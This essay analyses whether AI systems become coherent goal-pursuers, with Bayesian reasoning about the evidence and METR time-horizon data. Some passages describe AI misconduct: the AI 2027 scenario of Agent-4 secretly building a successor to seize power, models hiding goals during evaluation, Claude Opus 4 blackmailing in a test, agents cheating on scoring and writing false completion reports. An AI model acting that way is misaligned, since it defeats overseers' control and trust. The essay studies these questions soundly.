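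DragonGod called the argument low-confidence speculation and asked for research on which training conditions make systems more coherent. The commenters who replied didn't dispute that learned behaviour starts out as a collection of heuristics. One accepted this but thought that such an agent could still be goal-directed. Over time, its heuristics might stop conflicting without the agent becoming a maximiser of one utility function. Soares's argument doesn't depend on the agent being a utility maximiser, and a well-coordinated collection of heuristics could meet his definition of wanting.

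Another commenter thought that a model trained only to predict text is already coherent in one odd sense: its actions in one context don't undermine its actions in another, because its goal doesn't extend beyond its next output. Reinforcement learning rewards models less often and for a narrower range of results, so the commenter expected it to make them pursue narrower goals.

The most serious reply came from a commenter who argued that systems with little coherence could build very coherent ones. People, for example, don't maximise a fixed utility function, but they are building new kinds of AI. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence directly. We can only find one through a search process such as training, and such processes don't seem to produce utility maximisers. The commenter replied that we can always put a mind inside a program that prompts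 it for plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best one. This would be inefficient at first, but determined builders could improve it. The heuristics argument doesn't seem to rule this out, since it is about what training tends to produce, not what people or AI systems might build on purpose.

### Narrow rules inside language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) identified the parts of several language models that do simple arithmetic. It found that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method, like the one taught in schools, or memorised answers. Each neuron in a fairly small set responded to a pattern in the numbers and favoured the answers that fitted it. Some neurons, for example, became active when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. Together these simple rules explained most of the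 models' accuracy, and they were already the main source of it early in training.

Such rules can achieve much more together than separately. Suppose one group of rules places a sum within a range of ten and another determines its last digit. For two whole numbers below 100, 20 ranges and ten digits are enough to identify every possible sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a similar way. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5.

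Other results from 2025 are less favourable to the idea that models contain only narrow rules. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add them by something like rotation, which is closer to a general method. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often selected a rhyme before starting a line of rhyming verse and then wrote toward it, which is goal-directed behaviour on a very small scale.

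These studies make it more plausible that competence can grow out of many small parts, but they are weaker evidence about goals. A pocket calculator also consists of simple parts that reliably produce a sum, though none of them represents the sum as a goal. A large collection of narrow rules could likewise steer reliably toward one outcome, and we would have to study the behaviour of the whole to find out whether it does. Arithmetic is also a poor test of Soares's argument, because an addition problem doesn't contain unforeseen obstacles.

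### Coherent rollouts and incoherent weights

The sceptic thought the best objection to the heuristics argument was Ruthenis's, that the process carrying out a task tends to be coherent even if the minds involved are not. This objection largely defeats the heuristics argument as a prediction that agents will keep losing track of long tasks, because a heuristic such as "check the instructions before the next step" can bring a rollout back when it strays.

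But the objection doesn't settle whether the weights will acquire goals that hold across contexts. In a separate discussion, one participant thought that high capability implies only that a system can pursue goals capably, and that which goals it pursues may depend on the context.

Someone else replied that a system with context-dependent goals won't stay that way. A person who refuses free money every Tuesday, because they don't care about money on Tuesdays, will be annoyed on Wednesday and try to prevent it from happening again. Research requires at least some long-term goals, and an AI with such goals would have a similar reason to remove any habit that interferes with them.

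This resembles Ruthenis's claim that tendencies with long-term aims come to dominate a mind. Another commenter described how this could happen through cooperation. In the commenter's example, two ferrets operate a person like a robot. One wants bagels, and the other wants to argue on the internet. If the first sells the person's phone to buy bagels, and the second makes the person drop a box of bagels in order to argue, both get less than they would by agreeing on a plan. If they kept to the plan, they would look like a single agent to an observer.

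The sceptic pointed to the influence of data and environment, and also questioned whether heuristics have goals at all. A ferret can want bagels and recognise a good bargain, but a context-bound heuristic is usually much simpler. Ruthenis agreed that he had been speaking loosely, but still thought that heuristics contain something like early versions of goals, because training has shaped each of them to achieve something, and a mind that inspected its own heuristics might discover what that was.

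The Tuesday example also assumes abilities that today's models mostly lack. A person can remember on Wednesday what happened on Tuesday and change their own habits, but a rollout usually can't do either. For now, it is mostly developers who remove conflicts between a model's habits, and they are likely to start with the ones customers notice.

This could change if AI companies succeed at continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. What a model learned in one job could then affect its behaviour in the next, and habits that helped it achieve its goals might accumulate. One participant in the discussion with the sceptic noted that AI companies were openly working on continual learning and thought it very implausible that it was still five years away.

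### Whether incoherence would make a system safer

Sohl-Dickstein concluded from his survey that we should worry less about AI that turns against humanity because of an error in its goals. The writer gwern replied with a parody in which amoebas conclude that creatures as incoherent as humans are unlikely to do them much harm. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* treats this reply as a sufficient refutation of the essay.

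The parody shows that the conclusion depends on the premise that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Gwern thought this was plainly false. People have broken thermostats by accident, even though thermostats are perfectly consistent. Sohl-Dickstein's raters placed the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but it still passes laws that everyone in the country has to obey.

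A weaker premise, that the less coherent of two equally powerful agents does less harm, might be true. But we would need to know how quickly incoherence grows compared with power, and nobody has measured this. Gwern also suspected that estimates of an agent's power already take its incoherence into account. We usually judge an agent's power by what it manages to do, and its incoherence has already reduced that.

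*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes a similar suggestion by Lauro Langosco, who proposed asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. The notes add a thought experiment in which Congress can achieve almost anything it wants. It would still take useful intermediate steps, such as gathering resources, no matter how much its members disagreed. A system needs to be only somewhat coherent to do this, so a lack of supercoherence offers little protection.

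Sohl-Dickstein saw another advantage in incoherence because it gives warning. A supercoherent system with the wrong goal might cooperate until the moment it turned on people, whereas an incoherent system would be an obvious mess at every stage of development. The notes also give reasons to doubt this. The incoherence of DALL-E 2, an image generator, wasn't obvious throughout its development, and a very clever system could pretend to be less coherent than it was. According to the notes, Sohl-Dickstein later called it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of hot messes.

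*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how an AI system could take over even if its goals were incoherent. Its Agent-4 system does AI research and, like a person, has many conflicting heuristics instead of one simple goal. Agent-4 can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals, and it leaves most of that question for later. Meanwhile, it designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

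One commenter cited this story as an example of a well-known threat model that doesn't assume a coherent AI. The sceptic replied that Agent-4 has in effect become one continuous rollout. The sceptic thought an agent that ran many times longer than any of its training runs would probably drift from its goals, but might just as well become incoherent. The sceptic also doubted that developers would need to join an AI's separate contexts in this way, but would be somewhat more pessimistic if they did.

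The story shows that a system can seek power without first settling its conflicting preferences. But Agent-4's heuristics must still agree, in every part of a long and secret project, that Agent-4 should survive and keep growing. That would be a cross-context goal, even if everything else about Agent-4 remained incoherent. A system whose heuristics were completely tied to their contexts would have no such goal.

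David Johnston, in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, gave a better reason to find some incoherence reassuring. He started from a central claim of the pessimists, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. On this view, a model will at some point acquire a general ability to achieve things, even in unfamiliar situations, but training will do much less to determine what it tries to achieve in them.

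Johnston asked what such a model's failures would look like. It would know how to reach its goal, so it would have little reason to act at random, and its failures would mostly be consistent. For example, researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple video game, but it learned to travel to the right instead and made the same mistake reliably. If an advanced model's failures in new situations were scattered, this would suggest that its abilities had broken down there along with its aims. It would then be more likely to blunder than to pursue the wrong goal skilfully.

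A possible exception is a model that picked a goal at random and then pursued it competently. Johnston thought this would be unstable, because a model that kept losing track of what it had been doing might pick a different goal the next day and end up flailing despite its abilities.

Others objected that an excellent player sometimes acts at random on purpose, because in some games a predictable player is easy to beat. The critical post's author also thought that a model could hide its real goal and make only scattered, harmless mistakes while researchers were measuring it. Johnston replied that there are reasons to expect consistent behaviour from a scheming model, and that if evidence shows alignment keeping up with capabilities, we should lower our estimate of the danger. But he was unsure how good the evidence was, and suggested that a fair summary of the 2026 paper would have called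 its results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

Testing his argument also requires varying the context. If researchers only repeat the same prompt, a heuristic tied to that context may produce the same error every time, even though the model makes a different error in another context. The model would look consistent in each test but have no single goal across them. To find out whether a model is competently pursuing the wrong goal, researchers would have to compare its failures across many unfamiliar situations and see whether they lead to the same outcome.

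## When an incoherent model counts as evidence about later ones

The two arguments lead to different predictions about future systems, but often to the same predictions about current ones. An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis, given the model's current capability. Suppose a model loses track of any task longer than five minutes. Someone who thinks week-long tasks require coherent goals would expect this model to be incoherent, but so would someone who thinks heuristics are enough, so finding that it is incoherent gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

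The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If we start with even odds, a ratio of 2 raises the probability of the favoured hypothesis from 50% to 67%, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 91%.

### The claim that current models provide almost no data

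In December 2023, Ruthenis in effect argued for a ratio close to 1 in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some researchers had rejected the classic fears about AGI because language models showed no sign of plotting toward hidden goals. Ruthenis accepted this description of the models but replied that the fears were about a different class of system, one that models the world and plans in it as people do. He argued that studies of language models seemed relevant to such systems only because we call both "AI", and compared relying on them to examining the hand-written opponents in a 2000s video game to find out how a language model works.

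In his view, the lack of plotting showed that language models were not on the way to AGI. He thought developers could make them a thousand times larger without giving them agency, but that they would never invent whole new fields of science, because the same limit that kept them from being dangerous also restricted their ability. He feared that researchers would correctly conclude that language models were safe, later change the design to remove some weakness, and keep relying on the old conclusion after the change had made it false.

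Most of the objections were that the claim was too strong. One commenter would have accepted that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems, but thought that carefully designed experiments on current models could provide significant evidence. Ruthenis conceded that the title might be inaccurate and agreed that we can learn something about how training works from current models. He still denied that we can learn much about an AGI's limitations from theirs.

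Another commenter argued that developers could control language models far better than anyone can control an animal. Useful models might have needed drives of their own, as animals do. For example, a model might have summarised novels only because it loved doing so, and manipulated users into supplying more of them. The commenter treated developers' control as evidence, with a likelihood ratio between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1, that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-seeking. That would raise an estimate of 50% to between 60% and 67%. The commenter thought these updates should grow as systems come closer to AGI, and asked people who hadn't started updating when they would.

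Ruthenis answered with a story about a tribe that adopts a puppy from a technologically advanced city. The puppy grows up loyal, so the tribe concludes that the city's rulers are friendly too, but the rulers are already planning to wipe the tribe out. The commenter replied that the comparison would be fair if language models were only as capable as puppies, but that they do valuable intellectual work. The story also assumes that today's models and later systems have as little in common as the puppy and the rulers. This assumption has become harder to defend since 2023, because developers have built their strongest systems by extending language models.

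A later reviewer of the post took a position between these two, arguing that the theories that predict catastrophe also predict roughly the level of alignment that current models have. These theories predict disaster when an AI pursues a goal too complex to specify correctly, in real situations that nobody can simulate well, and is capable enough to make a catastrophic mistake. No AI system at the time worked under these conditions, so the good behaviour of existing systems did little to dispel the worry. But the reviewer thought existing AI still provided some relevant evidence. Fairly simple training methods had worked on a large variety of tasks, which suggests that these methods capture something general about intelligence.

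### Christiano's question

The defence that a model is too weak to count as evidence becomes less convincing as the model improves. Christiano made this point in his reply to Soares. He accepted that if AI systems could neither want things nor do long tasks, people who link the two should perhaps learn nothing from the absence of wants. But systems were already completing longer and longer tasks, so he thought the absence of wants was obviously some evidence against the link. He asked Soares to name a task that AI wouldn't manage until it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing the same kind of post after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

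A defender relayed a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it came up with the kind of indirect answer that researchers have proposed since, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. Soares did not expect the next generation of models to do this. His prediction is testable, but someone would have to train a large model from scratch to check it. The test also measures original thinking more directly than persistence or wanting.

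The commenter who offered the bet on AI-written novels suggested that the two sides could more easily poll randomly chosen AI researchers on how strongly a system seemed to want things, and leave the bet unresolved if the answer wasn't obvious. Sohl-Dickstein's survey shows that problems can arise when raters understand such a question differently, but a poll would still commit each side to a prediction before anyone knew the result.

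### An example with invented numbers

Hypothesis N is that competence at long tasks requires cross-context goals, and hypothesis H is that heuristics are enough. Each starts with a probability of 50%. All the probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose researchers test a model that can do only short tasks and find no cross-context goals. The probability of this result is 0.95 under N and 0.98 under H. Because the hypotheses start level, the new probability of N is its own figure divided by the sum of the two:

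0.95 / (0.95 + 0.98) = 49.2%

The researchers have learned almost nothing about N, however striking the model's incoherence may have been.

Suppose that they then test a model that completes tasks lasting weeks. If it shows no cross-context goals either, that result has probability 0.30 under N and 0.80 under H, so the probability of N falls from 50% to 27.3%. N remains possible because the test might have missed a goal. If the model does show coherent goals across contexts, that result has probability 0.70 under N and 0.20 under H, so the probability of N rises from 50% to 77.8%. This result is possible under H because training might produce lasting goals by accident, even if long tasks don't need them.

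Before the test, someone who accepts these numbers sees a 55% chance that the goals will be absent and a 45% chance that they will be present. The average of the two resulting estimates, weighted by these chances, is 50%. So anyone who counts coherent goals as support for N must also count their absence against it.

But the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose an alarming behaviour has a probability of 0.10 under N and 0.02 under H. Seeing it would raise the probability of N from 50% to 83%, while not seeing it would lower that probability only to 48%.

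### Moving the threshold

A supporter of N can avoid the fall to 27.3% by claiming that models become coherent only above human level. The long-task model hasn't reached that level, so the probability of its being incoherent is now 0.78 under N, against 0.80 under H. The probability of N then falls only to 49.4%.

Under the new version, if the model had shown coherent goals, the probabilities would have been 0.22 and 0.20, and N would have risen only to 52.4% instead of 77.8%. The new version is safe from today's evidence but can gain almost no support from it, so anyone who adopts it can no longer cite a goal-driven agent below human level as confirmation.

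The timing of the supporter's move also matters. Suppose that before the test, a pessimist divides the 50% for N equally between an early version, in which coherence comes with long tasks, and a late version, in which it comes only above human level. If the long-task model is incoherent, the early version falls from 25% to 11% and the late version rises from 25% to 29%, so N as a whole falls to 40%. A pessimist who switches to the late version after the test and still gives N 50% has not counted the early version's failed prediction against N.

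Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky of protecting their theory in this way. The three critics write for Mechanize, an AI company whose opponents say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter. They argue that a theory about current training methods is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

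In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that people can test safety methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work on the first attempt after it. Barnett and colleagues reply that most technologies develop gradually. They note that Microsoft would be hard to switch off but couldn't easily take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them.

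Such a gap would make mistakes more serious, but it wouldn't stop us from learning from earlier models. Engineers learn about a bridge by testing it with small loads, even if only the full load could make it collapse. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate reason to think that evidence from before the gap is weak.

One argument for discounting friendly behaviour is that developers train a chatbot until it insists that it is friendly, so it would probably say this whatever was going on inside it. This is a sound use of the likelihood ratio, because we would expect the statement whether or not the chatbot was friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that we could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the coworker might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is weak, because nobody has trained the coworker to bring cookies.

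Their criticism applies more strongly to Yudkowsky and Soares's use of bad behaviour as evidence. The two list cases such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, and claim that these look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. If these cases support the theory, then good behaviour in comparable situations must count at least slightly against it.

Ruthenis defended a different threshold in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* in 2026, after OpenAI claimed a major mathematical result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He thinks current methods can produce superhuman hackers, possibly dangerous enough to cause a global disaster, and can automate the kind of AI research that people do now. But he sees almost no new evidence since 2022 that these methods lead to unbounded progress in every field. He is looking for conceptually new ideas, and he thinks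 AI has produced all its mathematics so far by laboriously assembling known parts.

People could observe a model crossing this threshold, since even a small new insight would count. One commenter proposed keeping all material on general relativity out of a model's training data, giving the model a single textbook, and then setting it research tasks suitable for a graduate student. Experts would still have to agree on what counts as new. The test also measures ability, so a model could pass it without having any lasting goals.

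In 2023, Ruthenis wrote that language models were not going to do anything really interesting. He now compares the possible importance of current AI to that of the industrial revolution, so the limit on the models' ability seems to be higher than he expected. If models have reached this level without plotting, his claim that ability and danger share a limit should lose some credibility.

### Definitions that no success could meet

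Optimists can make their view just as hard to refute by defining coherence so that no successful agent could display it. If an agent finishes a six-month project, they can credit the program around the model. If the model did it without such a program, they can attribute its work to a large collection of heuristics. If it pursued the same goal in job after job, they can point out that it still didn't maximise a single, unchanging utility function. No agent with limited computing power will do that perfectly, so the probability of seeing it fail is near 1 under both hypotheses, at every level of capability. Sohl-Dickstein's "supercoherence" and DragonGod's "strong coherence" can make the optimists' view hard to refute in this way when people use them to judge how dangerous a system is.

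Barnett and colleagues come close to the same mistake. They point out that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and conclude that every case on Yudkowsky and Soares's list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They also set aside the strange behaviour that users can provoke with adversarial prompts. But models learn from human writing, and nearly every misdeed has a human precedent, so it is hard to think of a misdeed that would count against their theory.

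Both sides could avoid these problems by agreeing on a behaviour to look for. For example, they could ask whether an agent does its assigned jobs less well in order to bring about the same unassigned outcome in each of them. Researchers can check this without deciding whether the agent is "really" coherent.

### Levels, trends and repeated observations

Coherence can be low in the newest model and still be rising from one model to the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test finds signs of cross-context goals in 2%, 6% and 18% of situations for three successive models, each of which can complete tasks ten times as long as the last. The newest model is still incoherent most of the time, but the pattern fits N better than H. If all three models had scored 18%, the newest would be just as incoherent, but the pattern would fit H better.

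Researchers need to measure the trend in coherence against the length of tasks models can complete, because results from a year in which models get no better at long tasks can't test either hypothesis. They also need to check that the test still measures the same thing. Newer models may answer more consistently because they understand the questions better, even if their goals haven't changed.

Giving every new model the full weight of a fresh observation would also be a mistake. If five long-task models in a row showed no cross-context goals, applying the ratio of 0.30 to 0.80 five times would lower N from 50% to 0.7%. This calculation assumes that if we knew which hypothesis was true, one model's result would not help us predict the next.

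Successive models don't meet this condition. They share training data and methods, and their developers may all suppress the same kinds of behaviour. A blind spot in the test could also affect all five results. If a single shared cause explained all five results, the models would count as one observation and N would stay at 27.3%. A realistic estimate would lie between the two figures. We learn most from a model that differs from earlier ones in a way that matters to the dispute, for example because it can do much longer tasks or has had much more reinforcement learning.

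### Predictions for each kind of incoherence

N and H concern cross-context goals. The other three properties need their own probabilities because training affects each of them differently. *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes reinforcement learning as a process that gives patterns of thought more or less influence depending on the behaviour they cause. So training on tasks removes an inconsistency only if that inconsistency affects the behaviour that developers score.

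Persistence in models is now mostly a matter of degree. According to Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, agents on very large engineering projects make serious errors but can recover by investigating what isn't working, though they sometimes give up when they shouldn't. Many optimists would expect such recovery too, so further improvement would be evidence mainly against the view that agents will always lose track of long tasks.

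We also need to know whether a model's stated preferences affect what it does. In experiments from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, models gave consistent answers when asked to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved. The quality of their work changed when a prompt urged them to try harder or gave them a role to play, but not when better work would have brought about an outcome they had said they preferred. More consistent answers would therefore support the pessimists much more strongly if models also began to act on them.

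The table gives the predictions that follow most naturally from each side's arguments. Individual writers may hold weaker or mixed versions.

| Property | Does training on tasks penalise its absence? | What each side predicts as tasks lengthen | What result would embarrass each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task persistence | Yes, strongly. An agent that loses its goal fails the task. | **Pessimists:** Agents recover from more and more unforeseen obstacles. **Optimists:** Many expect the same, with heuristics and surrounding programs doing the work. Others expect agents to keep derailing. | **Pessimists:** Agents complete long, surprising projects although nothing keeps them on target. **Optimists who expect derailment:** Agents stay on target for months without outside help. |
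| Cross-context goals | Not directly. An agent can finish each job without carrying a goal into the next. | **Pessimists:** The same unassigned goals appear in more and more kinds of task. **Optimists:** Goals remain tied to instructions and situations. | **Pessimists:** Agents master months-long projects and still switch goals freely when their instructions change. **Optimists:** Agents sacrifice assigned work in many unrelated settings for the same unassigned outcome. |
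| Preference consistency | Only where a conflict between preferences spoils the work. | **Pessimists:** Choices become more consistent, especially where inconsistency is costly, and guide action. **Optimists:** Choices continue to vary with context and wording where this costs little. | **Pessimists:** Very capable agents keep losing money through circular choices. **Optimists:** Choices settle into one ranking across contexts, and models work harder for what they rank highest. |
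| Consistency of errors | Only indirectly. Training penalises scattered and consistent errors alike. | **Pessimists:** The remaining failures increasingly look like skilled pursuit of a wrong goal. **Optimists:** The remaining failures stay scattered or become more so. | **Pessimists:** The most capable models fail in ever more random ways on hard, unfamiliar tasks. **Optimists:** Failures in many unfamiliar situations lead to the same unintended outcome. |

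## How far training has already lengthened the tasks models complete

How much we can infer from the incoherence of today's models depends on how far the pressure to complete tasks has already pushed them toward the long tasks Soares had in mind. The best-known measurements of this progress come from METR.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the organisation's latest figures and explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, inside a program that gives the model tools, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the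 chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent keeps working. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may never have worked on a single task for 16 hours.

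METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. This is close to what Soares meant by a task with unforeseen obstacles.

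### From minutes to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The ranges are wide because METR has few long tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
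| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grew about 270-fold from the first row to the last, or roughly eight doublings in three years. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024.

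The rows down to Claude Opus 4.5 come from that January edition. In March, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following random variation too closely. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. That is about one month of progress at the pace since 2024, so it makes little difference to the trend.

The small size of the task collection is a more serious problem. The January edition had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said she didn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, although she works at METR. She had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but after less than three months she considered her forecasts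 for software engineering much too conservative. METR warned when it added Mythos Preview in May that its tasks could not be used to reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

In November 2026, METR published a new edition with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same account, the length of tasks models can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months.

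### What the tasks leave out

The choice of tasks affects the result. When METR changed its collection of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for the earliest GPT-4 fell by 35%. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. They have clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

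An agent can also pass an automatic test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR's reviewers look for such runs and correct their scores. If a model cheats often, its horizon may depend heavily on whether these runs are counted as successes, counted as failures or excluded. The agent may work very persistently in such a run, but toward something other than the assigned task.

The November edition included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check success quickly, so task pressure has probably had less effect on this kind of work. But designing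 a good test doesn't obviously require more persistence than a week of programming, so these failures may reflect poor judgement rather than losing track of the goal.

### Slips and recoveries

The calculation for an agent that drifts from its aim also applies to ordinary mistakes, and it shows how a small gain in reliability can produce a much longer horizon. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps falls to 50% when

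*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If *p*, the agent's chance of completing each step, is 0.99, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If *p* is 0.999, it has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the agent could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

An agent can achieve the same gain by correcting its mistakes. Suppose it still makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, so the agent also reaches 693 steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

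Real agents don't have the same chance of error at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that required no planning. Models were given a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn they had to add the numbers for a few of those words to a running total. Large models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on.

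This happened partly because models made more mistakes when their context already contained their own mistakes, which the researchers confirmed by planting errors in the record of earlier turns. A language model continues the text it is given, and another error is a more likely continuation of a text full of errors. Larger models also showed the effect, but models that reasoned in writing before answering largely avoided it.

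This experiment separates failing to carry out a task from losing sight of its goal. The models had the instructions in their context throughout, and the task gave them no competing goal. They failed because they made mistakes in addition, and they could have continued for longer without any change in how strongly they pursued a correct total.

Recovery from mistakes is better evidence of wanting in the behaviourist sense, because the agent has to compare its result with the intended one and correct the difference. But it can make that comparison using a written instruction or an automatic test, and it needs to do so only until the task ends.

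### Testing a constant rate of failure

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the calculation about steps to model METR's results. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. If so, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed number of those minutes, as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life.

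The model makes a precise prediction about the two horizons:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, a ratio of 0.32. METR measured 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The 50% horizon could have been anywhere from 110 to 1,268 minutes, but even 110 minutes gives a ratio of 0.25.

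The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon on the task collection used at the time was about 137 minutes. At a constant rate of failure, it would have had a 63% chance of completing a 90-minute task, so it would have succeeded six times in a row only about 6.5% of the time, and less often on longer tasks.

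A little variation in difficulty is enough to produce the low ratio. Suppose a model can't do 16% of tasks at any length because it lacks some piece of knowledge, and fails at a constant rate on the rest. Its overall success rate is then 80% at the length where it completes 95% of the tasks it is able to do, and 50% at the length where it completes 60% of them. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon falls from 0.32 to 0.09, which matches Claude Opus 4.5's ratio.

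Measurement errors could also contribute. If METR underestimates how long some tasks take, those tasks will look like short ones that models unexpectedly fail. The regularisation mistake may have distorted the shape of the curve too. The risk of failure might also drop as an agent gets further into a task, for example because most serious misunderstandings occur near the start.

GPT-5 had the same outcome in every run on about two-thirds of tasks of similar length. This suggests that it failed more often because it lacked a skill than because it lost track of its goal. If losing track had been the main cause, we would expect it to succeed in some runs and fail in others on many of these tasks. This isn't proof, because some tasks may cause a model to lose track of its goal in every run.

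*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that scores on a test of about ten steps correlated strongly with scores on many tests that take hundreds. This is another hint that endurance over many steps is not a separate ability that models mostly lack, since such a short test would be unlikely to predict one.

### Training for length

Developers have several ways to lengthen the tasks their models complete. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes one in unusual detail. To improve a fairly small model with 35 billion weights, the team trained it on longer sequences of actions instead of making it larger, and called the result Agents-A1.

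The team first trained the model to imitate about 100,000 records of models doing research, programming and other work. The records averaged 45,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For the research tasks, the team removed records with wrong answers, very short histories or obvious guessing. In the programming tasks, the agent had a notebook that remained available after the surrounding program summarised older parts of its context. The model therefore learned from examples of long work on a task, some of it with outside help for memory.

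The team then trained specialist versions for different kinds of work, using reinforcement learning for several of them. For web research, they chose about 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly some of the time. The model made eight attempts at each question, with up to 300 tool calls per attempt. Correct answers raised its score, and repeated or needlessly long searches lowered it.

For other work with tools, the team said they had to score whole attempts because an agent that chooses the wrong tool early may not discover the consequences until many turns later. It can also stop too soon and write a fluent report of a task it hasn't finished. Imitation alone didn't reliably teach the model when to use a tool, how to recover from an error or when a task was complete, which are all parts of task persistence.

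If every failed attempt simply scored zero, the model couldn't learn that some had come much closer than others. The team therefore also checked each attempt against a list of requirements. The training signal for attempt *i* was

*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ(outcome) + 0.5 × *A*ᵢ(progress)

where the second term applied only to failures. The first term compares an attempt's result with those of other attempts at the same task, and the second compares its progress with that of the other failures. An attempt that met four requirements out of five would thus count as less bad than one that met a single requirement. Unlike the hour-by-hour review that one of Soares's critics proposed, this method rewards final success directly. The list only helps to rank the failures.

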